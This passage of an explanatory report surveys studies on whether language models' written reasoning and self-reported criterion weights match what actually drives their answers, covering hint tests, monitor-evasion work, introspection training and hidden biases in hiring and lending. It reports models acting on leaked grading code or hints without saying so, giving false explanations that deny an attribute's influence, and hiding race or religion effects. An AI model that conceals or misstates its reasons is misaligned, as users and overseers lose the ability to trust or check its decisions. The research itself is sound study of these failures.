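However, the mistakes differed between rows. The researchers changed numbers or operations such as addition in the maths problems, and inserted false statements elsewhere, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Wrong numbers may simply have affected Gemma's answers less than false statements did.

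Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. They put false statements into the GSM8K problems and wrong numbers into a set of harder arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard:

| Type of mistake | GSM8K | Harder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of mistake led to wrong answers more often on the harder problems, so the type of mistake can't explain the whole pattern. On the harder arithmetic, though, wrong numbers led to wrong answers more than three times as often as false statements did. On two other sets of puzzles, about counting and true-or-false expressions, wrong numbers led to wrong answers slightly less often than false statements did.

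In a statistical model that Jia and Mu fitted to all the results, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation. This figure makes the result look tidier than it is, because it leaves out the variation the model doesn't explain. Also, false statements did less damage on the harder arithmetic than on MMLU, even though the harder arithmetic ranks at the top of the difficulty scale.

Comparisons within MMLU are more convincing because the question format and the types of mistake are the same in every subject. In high-school psychology, where Gemma normally got 93% of questions right, 7.5% of the mistakes led to a wrong answer. In college mathematics, where it normally got 36% right, 52.2% of the mistakes did.

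Two people also checked 500 of the continuations. They agreed with the automatic labels for wrong answers on GSM8K and MMLU, but on BIG-Bench Hard they found that 40% of the answers they checked that the software had marked wrong were correct. In a random sample of 60 continuations, the error rates were 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard. The order is the same as in the main results, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is much smaller.

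### Models trained to reason

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, and with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which had training specifically for reasoning. The table gives the percentage of mistakes that led to a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
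| Llama | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma, with higher rates in line with its lower accuracy. But the kind of task must matter too, because Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard were about equally accurate, yet a mistake was more than three times as likely to mislead Gemma.

DeepSeek usually recovered from mistakes, even on questions it found hard. Jia and Mu suggest that its training gave it a habit of checking its work. They included only its answers with at least four steps, which left out many of the easier MMLU questions. Another, simpler reason may be that DeepSeek had already worked out the answer. It reasons at length before it writes out the steps of its solution, and the researchers changed only those steps.

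A low error rate does not always mean that a model ignored its written reasoning. A model that writes "Wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has clearly used the mistaken step, even though its answer doesn't change. Jia and Mu tried to separate such corrections from cases where the model ignored the mistake, using another language model as a judge. Depending on its instructions, the judge classified between 4% and 89% of the continuations with a right answer as ignoring the mistake. Even when a model ignores a mistaken step, it may rely on a correct step that it writes afterward.

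The experiment therefore gives better evidence about hard questions, where the text often determined the answer, than about easy ones. It also does not test whether the text describes what the network computed. Jia and Mu point out that a model could solve an easy problem internally and still describe its solution accurately.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning ends

If the text contributes to an answer, the answer should become easier to predict as the model writes. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. Both are open models that reason at length. At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

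- *Probe*: a small program, trained for the purpose, reads the network's internal numbers.
- *Forced answer*: the researchers stop the model and make it choose an option immediately.
- *Text reader*: another language model reads the question and the reasoning so far, and either names the answer that the reasoning has reached or reports that there isn't one yet.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right near the start, long before the text reader could name an answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much less accurate and improved as the model wrote. The difference in how fast the probe and the text reader improved was also smaller on GPQA. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 0.417 on MMLU to 0.012 on GPQA, where 0 means that the two improved at the same rate. For GPT-OSS, it fell from 0.435 to 0.227.

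In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. In another example, about Python, the probe at first favoured an answer based on an older version of the language. Its prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

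Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning in the first example "performative". When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens with the same loss of accuracy, so even on hard questions a good deal of the reasoning was unnecessary.

An early answer doesn't prove that the reasons in the text are false, though. A doctor may recognise an illness at once and then check the symptoms, which may be what led to the diagnosis in the first place. A model could do something similar. The early forced answers show that it didn't need the rest of the text to choose an option, but not which features of the question led to the choice.

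Reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realisations in DeepSeek-R1's text are some evidence that the model was unsure. They appeared in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in other responses. Because they sometimes appeared even when the probe was confident throughout, a reader can't rely on any single instance as a sign of uncertainty.

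A medical study provides weaker evidence. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23% of the removals changed the answer, but the share was higher on hard questions. For one model, MiniMax-M2.5, it rose from about 4% on easy questions to 38% on hard ones.

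Only 23 of the questions counted as hard, and Bolla and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. They also found that removing a concept changed the answer more often when a model already gave different answers to the same question on different runs. A model whose answers vary in this way might change its answer after any edit, so some of the removed concepts may not have mattered. Jia and Mu's experiment is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem because, when a mistake led to a wrong answer, the model's continuation also reused more of the inserted words, which suggests that the mistake itself had an effect.

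### Hints that models don't mention

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured completeness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions from MMLU and GPQA, with and without a hint towards one option. The six types of hint included a suggestion from the user, an answer in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. When the model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint and relied on it.

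When a hint in the prompt changed their answer, Claude mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both mentioned it less often on GPQA, the harder benchmark, than on MMLU, even though one would expect a model to need its written reasoning more on GPQA.

The exact rates are not very reliable. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open models and got a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure. Its hints were more explicit, and the model version and judging method may also have differed. When the hint was a professor's opinion, software that mostly searched for key phrases counted 97.3% of the chains of thought as faithful, while a version of Claude that judged whether the answer relied on the hint counted only 53.9%. A chain of thought can easily mention a professor and then give other reasons for agreeing.

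In one run of a hint test, DeepSeek-R1 had to advise on an 87-year-old patient who was refusing insulin and understood that she would die without it. Leaked grading code pointed to asking a court for a legal guardian. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly concluded that a competent patient may refuse treatment, but it kept returning to the code. Its final reply recommended a guardian, gave sensible-sounding reasons about protecting an isolated patient, and did not mention the code. One version of Claude judged the reasoning faithful because it showed the code's influence, while an older version judged it unfaithful because DeepSeek-R1 had argued against using the code.

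In this case, what readers learn also depends on whether they see the model's reasoning or only its final reply. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that the 12 models acknowledged hints in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final replies only 28.6% of the time. Someone who asks a model for policy advice may see only the reply.

Disagreements between judges are less of a problem for the comparison between MMLU and GPQA, since Chen and colleagues used the same method for both. But they counted only the cases where the hint changed the answer, which weakens the comparison because wrong hints changed answers more often on GPQA. When a model strongly favors one answer to an easy question, it may switch only if the hint plays a substantial part in its reasoning, which it can then describe. On a hard question where two options look equally good, a hint may change the answer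 without any discussion. The hard and easy cases could therefore involve different kinds of influence.

### A hard question with an easy hint

Scott Emmons and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish reasoning that does some of the computation from reasoning that rationalises an answer the model could have reached without it. The text has to contain any steps the model needs to write out to get the answer, but if there are none, it can be about almost anything.

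For hints, this means the difficulty of using the hint matters more than the difficulty of the question. Even when a GPQA question takes pages of chemistry to solve, a hint like "the answer is B" takes no work to use, so the model can pick it up in a forward pass and never write about it. The chemistry it writes may still be a real attempt to solve the problem, and may affect the answer in other ways.

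Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite Unfaithfulness* (2025). They made the hints harder, so that a model had to work something out before it could use one. The models then tended to show in their reasoning that they had used the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) similarly summarises both studies as finding that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well.

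That summary needs qualifying, because a model can need its text for one part of a task and not for another. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that even when damaging a chain of thought changes the answer, the model may not have relied on the chain alone or put all the relevant computation into words. Zaman and Srivastava found chains that affected the answer without mentioning the hint. These would pass a test of whether the answer depends on the chain, even though they are incomplete.

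Emmons and colleagues' distinction is therefore most useful when applied to single influences rather than whole explanations. If working out an influence takes several steps that the model can't do in a forward pass, some trace of it should appear in the text. But the model doesn't need to write down an influence that is simple to apply, however hard the rest of the task is.

### What carries over to policy choices

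Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with right answers. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by how often a model was right, and tested only questions it had answered correctly. Their measure can't be applied to a city's choice between bus lanes and a congestion charge, because there is no correct answer to check against. That choice may be hard because people disagree about how much fairness matters, and that kind of difficulty doesn't add steps to the calculation.

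Some parts of a policy choice resemble the test questions. If a model has to write down the steps to estimate a metro line's cost, a mistake in those steps could carry through to its recommendation.

A screening rule is more like an easy hint, because a model can apply it without writing it down. A long, careful chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is complete, even if every calculation in it contributed to the answer.

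Weighing several criteria also makes tests of dependence harder to interpret. In a chain of arithmetic, one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. In a weighted sum, it may make no difference. Suppose a model uses the equal weights of Process 2 and writes down all 30 ratings, and a researcher changes the speed rating for bus lanes:

| Speed rating in the text | Score for bus lanes | Score for parking fees | Recommendation |
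|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (original) | 6.8 | 6.2 | Bus lanes |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.2 | Bus lanes |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.2 | Parking fees |

The model's answer depends on the written rating every time, but a researcher who tried only the smaller change would conclude that the text had no effect. Bolla and colleagues' medical test has the same problem, because a diagnosis may rest on several symptoms and stay the same when any one of them is removed. If answers rarely changed on a policy task, that would therefore be weaker evidence that they don't depend on the written reasoning than the same result on a maths problem.

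The results count against a simple version of the regime view, that models stop using their written reasoning once a task becomes complicated. On tasks that break down into steps, the models tested by Jia and Mu and by Lanham and colleagues generally used it more. But none of these experiments involved the kind of judgement that supporters of the regime view have in mind, where the answer comes from an overall impression and there may be no steps.

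Models may also depend less on their written reasoning as they improve, because a task that is hard for one model can be easy for the next. Boppana and colleagues found that the final answer to an MMLU question was predictable earlier in the reasoning of the full DeepSeek-R1 than in that of smaller models trained from it. Lanham and colleagues had similarly found that larger models relied less on their reasoning. A future model might write the same analysis of the six traffic policies as a current one but need less of it to reach its recommendation.

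## Can a model report how much weight it gave each criterion?

A model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer, but researchers can also ask the model directly how much weight it gave each criterion. Five numbers would completely describe Process 2, the version of the traffic decision with no cut-off. Researchers can compare the reported weights with weights inferred from the model's choices, as they do with people, but they also have to rule out that the model is just guessing conventional weights.

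### Teaching models preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around the guessing problem by giving models random preferences. They used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini:

1. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth was buying a condo, for example, and Thor was buying a refrigerator.
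2. For each character, they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, such as a condo's floor area or ceiling height. A negative weight means that the character wants less of something.
3. They used the weights to work out 50 choices for each character, each between two options, and trained the models on all 5,000. The training examples gave the options and the choice but never the weights.
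4. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and inferred the weights by regression.
5. In separate conversations, they showed the models two options and asked for the five weights instead of a choice. They did this ten times for each character and averaged the answers.

The separate conversations matter because a model that could see its earlier choices might work out the weights from them, as an observer would.

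Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models some practice at reporting and tested them again. The correlations were:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and inferred weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and inferred weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Original model's reports and the trained model's inferred weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

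The last row is a control for guessing. Common sense should not help a model guess the weights, since Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo as a large one. But the training did not work perfectly, so some of a model's original preference for large condos could have survived and affected its choices, which would make a conventional guess partly right. The researchers therefore asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, for the same weights. Their answers had almost no relation to how the trained models chose, so leftover common sense can explain very little of the 0.54.

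### How good is a correlation of 0.54?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance (spread) in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% of the variance in its inferred weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29). After practice, they accounted for about 55%.

Much of the 0.54 correlation could come from getting only the direction of each preference right. Suppose a model answers 100 or −100 for every attribute. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, getting every direction right would give a correlation of about 0.87, and getting 81% of them right would give 0.54. A correlation of 0.54 doesn't show that the model can report whether a weight is 20 or 80. A resident might learn from such a report that a model counts cost against a policy, but not whether it gives cost more weight than fairness.

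However, the inferred weights are only estimates from 50 choices. Even a perfect report would not have matched them exactly, so these figures may somewhat understate how accurately the models reported their weights.

### Does practice improve self-knowledge?

For practice, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half, so the models had to apply what they learned to characters whose weights they had never seen written down. The researchers then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

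The improvement carried over to preferences the models already had. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, without training the models on any of their choices, so the answers depended on the models' existing assumptions about what each character would want. Practice on the original characters raised the correlation between reported and inferred weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

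Some of this gain may come from the model understanding the question better. In a follow-up experiment, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) used a version of the same prompt. The prompt asks how heavily the model weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, but does not explain what a negative number means. A model that took the number to mean importance might answer 80 for noise when its choices implied −80. A few dozen correct examples would correct this misreading without teaching the model anything about how it chooses.

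The weights behind existing preferences were also not assigned at random, so a model could report them accurately by knowing what most people want from a cereal. The researchers did not compare its reports with another model's guesses.

After practice, the correlations were close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their experiments with people choosing homes. But those people reported on nine attributes and had no practice.

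### Accurate reports without introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical of many claims that models can examine their own processing. They call the Plunkett experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, and agree that it rules out guessing from common sense. But they think it doesn't rule out that training stored a fact about each character. A model trained on Macbeth's choices may have learned separately to choose small condos for him and to describe him as someone who likes them. Its report would then be accurate without depending on how it chose.

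Morris and Plunkett (2025), two members of Plunkett's team, make the same point about their own work in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They give the example of someone who has read that people judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind. That person may correctly say "I do that too" without ever having noticed it happen.

A report of this kind can still be faithful, but it is less dependable. Morris and Plunkett point out that training can't store a description for every situation a model might meet. A stored description could also go out of date if a developer changed how the model chooses.

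### Models that choose well before they can report

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, in five sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose as the characters would, with correlations of about 0.9 between the assigned weights and those inferred from the models' choices. Only the largest began to report the weights accurately. The 4-billion and 8-billion models tended to report the reverse of how they chose, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

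They then trained the largest model with better settings and tested it at two points:

| Training steps | Assigned and inferred weights | Reported and inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A developer who tested only the model's choices at step 1,000 would have found that it worked well and had no reason to suspect its reports. Google's Gemma 4 models did not show this delay between accurate choices and accurate reports. Again, only the larger of the two models tested, with 31 billion parameters, both chose and reported accurately, and it developed the two abilities together. The smaller model's reports stayed poor.

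Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from successive layers of Qwen3 to find out what had changed inside it. The preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the model from step 3,000 than in the one from step 1,000. This could matter if some layers already turn preferences into words, because a preference stored after those layers would come too late to affect the report.

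A further experiment supports this explanation. After ordinary training, the 14-billion-parameter model had failed to report how much weight it gave each criterion. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, its accuracy was at chance or worse.

The researchers also looked for signs that accurate reports come from the same source as the choices. They built 32 pairs of models that all chose well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. For each model, they estimated which of the newly trained parameters mattered for choosing and which for reporting, then compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The accurate reports therefore seem to have drawn partly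 on what produced the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is wrong.

In most of these tests, the models answered without writing any reasoning. In one run with reasoning switched on, the reports stayed fairly accurate even early in training, possibly because the model could use that reasoning to imagine a few choices and work out the weights from them.

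### Newer models and broader questions

More advanced commercial models may report their weights well without special training. In *Worth the Weight*, people and models chose between homes that varied on six attributes, then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o was less accurate than the people, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate. These were the models' own preferences, so a good guess about what matters in a home could produce the same result.

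Models are much worse at describing their general habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models report about themselves with their measured behaviour, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored). The average correlation was 0.04. When the models received a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions reached a correlation of 0.19, but an analyst's predictions from the same record reached 0.28. Any private knowledge the models may have had of their habits gave them no advantage over the analyst.

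### Naming the criterion that decided a choice

A resident who objects to a decision usually wants to know what decided that case. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models could name the deciding factor. The title refers to the idea that a stable pattern of behaviour can count as a belief, whatever is going on inside the model.

Four families of models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. For policies, the goal was to do the most for a community over five years. Each policy had a rating of low, medium or high for effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation, and neither policy was better on everything. The model gave its choice and the most important attribute behind it.

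Freedman and Toni used 400 problems on each topic to infer the models' weights and another 100 to test them. They measured how much each attribute contributed to a choice:

contribution = inferred weight × difference between the options

Suppose effectiveness has a weight of 1.2 and safety has a weight of 0.8. If one policy is better than another by one level on effectiveness and two levels on safety, effectiveness contributes 1.2 and safety contributes 1.6. Safety influenced this choice more, even though effectiveness has the larger weight.

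Over the three topics, the inferred weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute that the model named was the one with the largest contribution only 61.0% of the time. Asking for a score for every attribute in a separate conversation was no better, at 61.3%. The models did best on policies:

| Model | Choices predicted, little or no reasoning | Choices predicted, more reasoning | Attribute matched, little or no reasoning | Attribute matched, more reasoning |
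|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.7% | 89.0% | 80.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 81.4% | 85.8% | 55.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.7% | 86.8% | 70.3% | 78.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 45.8% |

More reasoning improved the match for the first three models on all three topics, as the scale view predicts. Ministral's match got worse, but its two settings are separately trained versions of the model, and its reasoning version's choices were also harder to predict.

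The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% is hard to interpret. When the weights predicted the wrong choice, the attribute with the largest contribution favoured the option the model had rejected, so a model that gave a reason for its actual choice could not match that attribute. Without those cases, the match rate would be about 61.0 ÷ 80.4, or 76%.

The average result may be little better than guessing, because an option often had only one or two advantages to name. If the ratings were drawn evenly, a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would match between about 59% and 77% of the time, depending on how often it chose the option with more advantages. On policies, GPT-5-mini did much better than guessing.

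Some mismatches were also close calls. The models named a different attribute 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest in size, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart.

A counterfactual test gives clearer evidence. In three of the settings, Freedman and Toni tested the 314 cases where the model named an attribute other than the one with the largest contribution. Removing the attribute with the largest contribution changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the named one changed it 36.0% of the time. The named attribute often influenced the choice, but it was usually not the main influence.

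Freedman and Toni also tried a problem with six attributes, about protecting a hospital from cyberattacks. GPT-5-mini named the attribute with the largest contribution 64.4% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 56.0% of the time. Both figures are within the range of the same models' results with four attributes, although the counting method was slightly more generous. Going from four criteria to six did not obviously reduce accuracy, but the increase is too small to reveal the kind of sudden drop that the regime view predicts.

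The study offers some evidence on whether models judge by an overall impression. Freedman and Toni replaced the weighted sum with a table that had a separate entry for each combination of differences. If the models had been reacting to whole combinations, the table should have predicted their choices better than the weighted sum did. It predicted 80.6% of them, almost the same as the weighted sum. Each entry was based on only a few problems, so the table could have missed subtler patterns. Still, on these tasks, a short list of weights described the choices about as well as anything else the researchers tried.

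### Telling a model to change its weights

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, tested how a model's answer changes when someone changes the weights it stated. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the model a text, such as a film review, and ask how likely it is to be positive. Also ask for the factors behind the answer and a weight for each, and have the model condense them to five.
2. Change the weights by small random amounts, send them back with the same text and factors, and ask for a new probability. Repeat this many times.
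3. Fit a straight-line formula to the results: p = β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₅w₅.

Here p is the probability, w₁ is the weight of the first factor and β₁ is how strongly the answer responds to that weight. R² measures the fit as the share of the variation in the answers that the formula accounts for. It ranged from 0.42 for GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews to 0.16 for Claude 3.5 Haiku on hateful text. The fit was worse where a model was already nearly certain, because changing the weights then barely changed its answer.

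Unlike the other experiments, LAMP lets the model choose its own factors, as a planner would have to. However, the researchers don't claim to test faithfulness, and their results can't establish it. A model told to give more weight to the acting may follow the instruction whether or not the acting had affected its first answer. Likewise, if a city told its model to double the weight on fairness and the recommendation changed, the city would learn that the model can follow weights, but not whether it had used the original ones.

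The researchers also had a language model rewrite the texts to reflect the changed weights, and the formula predicted the answers to the new texts fairly well. In one review, "thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging". This edit makes the film seem better but doesn't change how much that quality counts. The equivalent in the traffic example would be raising the congestion charge's rating for public support instead of caring less about public support.

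For a set of medical cases, three specialists judged whether each factor pushed the diagnosis in the direction they expected. On this measure of plausibility, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the specialists was 0.697, higher than their agreement with each other, which was 0.635.

### Cut-offs and long lists

None of these experiments tested whether a model can report a screening rule. Plunkett and colleagues had every character choose by a weighted sum, so their models had no cut-offs to learn.

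Freedman and Toni's models could have used cut-offs, but the analysis would have missed them. It counts only the difference between two ratings, so it treats low against medium the same as medium against high. Suppose a model rejects any policy with a low safety rating but otherwise gives safety little weight. The difference between low and medium would decide the choice and the difference between medium and high would hardly matter, yet the analysis would average them into one moderate weight. Even the table of combinations has this problem, because it also uses differences.

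The report format would also have hidden a cut-off. Atkinson and colleagues' prompt allows only five names and five numbers, so a model could not have reported that it ruled out every noisy condo, even if it could detect this. Morris and colleagues asked people about their choice rules, and people reported these less accurately than their weights.

Researchers could adapt the method by giving Macbeth a random limit on noise as well as random weights, then asking the model to state the limit. Because the limit would be random, common sense wouldn't help the model guess it.

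They would also need more than two options. When a model chooses between two condos, it rejects only one, and five weights may be enough to explain why. But a model choosing among 600 housing policies might seriously consider only ten, and a resident could not tell from a list of weights why it left out the other 590.

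## Do explanations name what decided the outcome?

In most experiments on criterion weights, researchers supplied the criteria, so a model could misjudge a criterion's importance but could not leave it out. A prose explanation can omit the consideration that decided the outcome and include reasons that made no difference. Researchers can check for both problems with counterfactual tests.

### Comparing stated and real influences

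In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man with high intelligence and a compassionate personality. The other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else. If age or skills had decided the outcome, the model should have kept choosing the 26-year-old. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, who was now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age and skills but never gender.

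The full method repeats this test for everything in a question that might matter:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, such as the applicants' ages.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers. The shift in its answers is the concept's real effect.
4. GPT-4o reads the explanations and counts how often they imply that the concept influenced the answer.
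5. The researchers calculate the correlation between the real effects and these counts.

They measure the shift in answers with a standard formula:

effect = sum over the possible answers of q × ln(q ÷ p)

Here p is how often the model gives an answer to the original question, and q is how often it gives that answer after the change. The effect is 0 if p and q are equal. For the nurses, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74), or about 0.42.

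Matton and colleagues tried the method on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. A score of 1 would mean that the model's explanations cited concepts exactly in line with their real effects:

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the scores are rough. GPT-4o's medical score could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65, so the table does not show that the oldest model gives the most faithful explanations.

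One social question tested by Matton and colleagues describes a low-income man and a rich man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, explaining that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the words about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had an effect of 0.64 and the men's tasks had an effect of 0.03, yet GPT-4o cited the tasks in every explanation and never cited wealth. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to be careful with questions like this, which would be a legitimate reason for its answer that the explanations left out.

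In one medical question, Claude has to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice and later refused fluids and food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, with an effect of 0.32, but Claude's explanations never cited it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10, so a doctor who relied on them would double-check details that mattered less to the answer.

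The method can miss an influence when two concepts carry the same information, because removing either one leaves the other in place. It also depends on GPT-4o to write the altered questions and read the explanations, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes.

### Influences missing from hiring and lending decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on a filtering task, deciding which job applicants to interview. It gave the models real résumés, with the names changed to suggest a different race or gender, and every prompt told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in a simple version of the task. When the prompts included details about a real company, such as a description of its culture from its careers page, several leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points.

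This bias disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that a strict cut-off leaves many good candidates close to the line, where a small influence can determine whether they are accepted. Across all the tests, the gap in interview rates reached 12 points, and wherever there was a bias, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

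Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o read it. They also looked closely at 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the name suggested a different race or gender, and again found no mention of either. Some of these decisions may have been so close that almost any edit would have changed them. But chance changes should go in both directions about equally often, and Claude's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates.

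To test the cause more directly, the researchers found patterns in the internal numbers of four open models that differed by race and gender, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint. The bias fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, so the models had been using information about race and gender that their explanations left out.

Karvonen and Marks knew which influences they were looking for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for influences that nobody had thought to check. A language model reads a few applications and suggests what might affect the decision. The software then writes two versions of each application, one with more of that attribute and one with less, and compares the decisions. It reports a hidden influence if two things are true:

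- The attribute shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain.
- Where the decision changed, the model's reasoning cites the attribute no more than 30% of the time.

The second condition is generous to the models, because writing that an attribute was "not a factor" counts as citing it.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In one pair of loan applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other and wrote that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion changed its decision, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

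Other hidden influences included how formally an application was written and, for one model, whether a job applicant spoke Spanish. The effects were mostly between 2 and 6 points. Many influences, such as how close a job applicant lived to the workplace, did appear in the models' explanations.

Because the effects are small, religion made no difference to the outcome for most loan applicants, and an explanation that left it out could still be complete. But applicants can't tell from the explanation whether they are among the exceptions. The stated reason may also be partly true. Claude probably did consider the debt, and a borderline ratio may be why one sentence could change the decision. But if a model cites the same ratio for both a rejection and an approval, the ratio doesn't explain why the decisions differ.

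An explanation can mention an influence and still misstate its role. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast brought up race and gender far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in the loan task, it wrote that such details were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the attribute affected the decision anyway, that statement is false, which is worse than an omission.

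These results fit the earlier evidence from planted hints, since a model can react to a name without reasoning step by step. Karvonen and Marks likewise suggest that written reasoning may leave out such influences in tasks like résumé screening, where a model can easily give acceptable reasons for either decision.

### Supplying what a rejected option lacked

A model that narrows down a long list must reject most of the options, and it may explain a rejection by naming something the option lacks. That kind of reason is easy to test by adding the missing thing and asking again. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this test on six open models.

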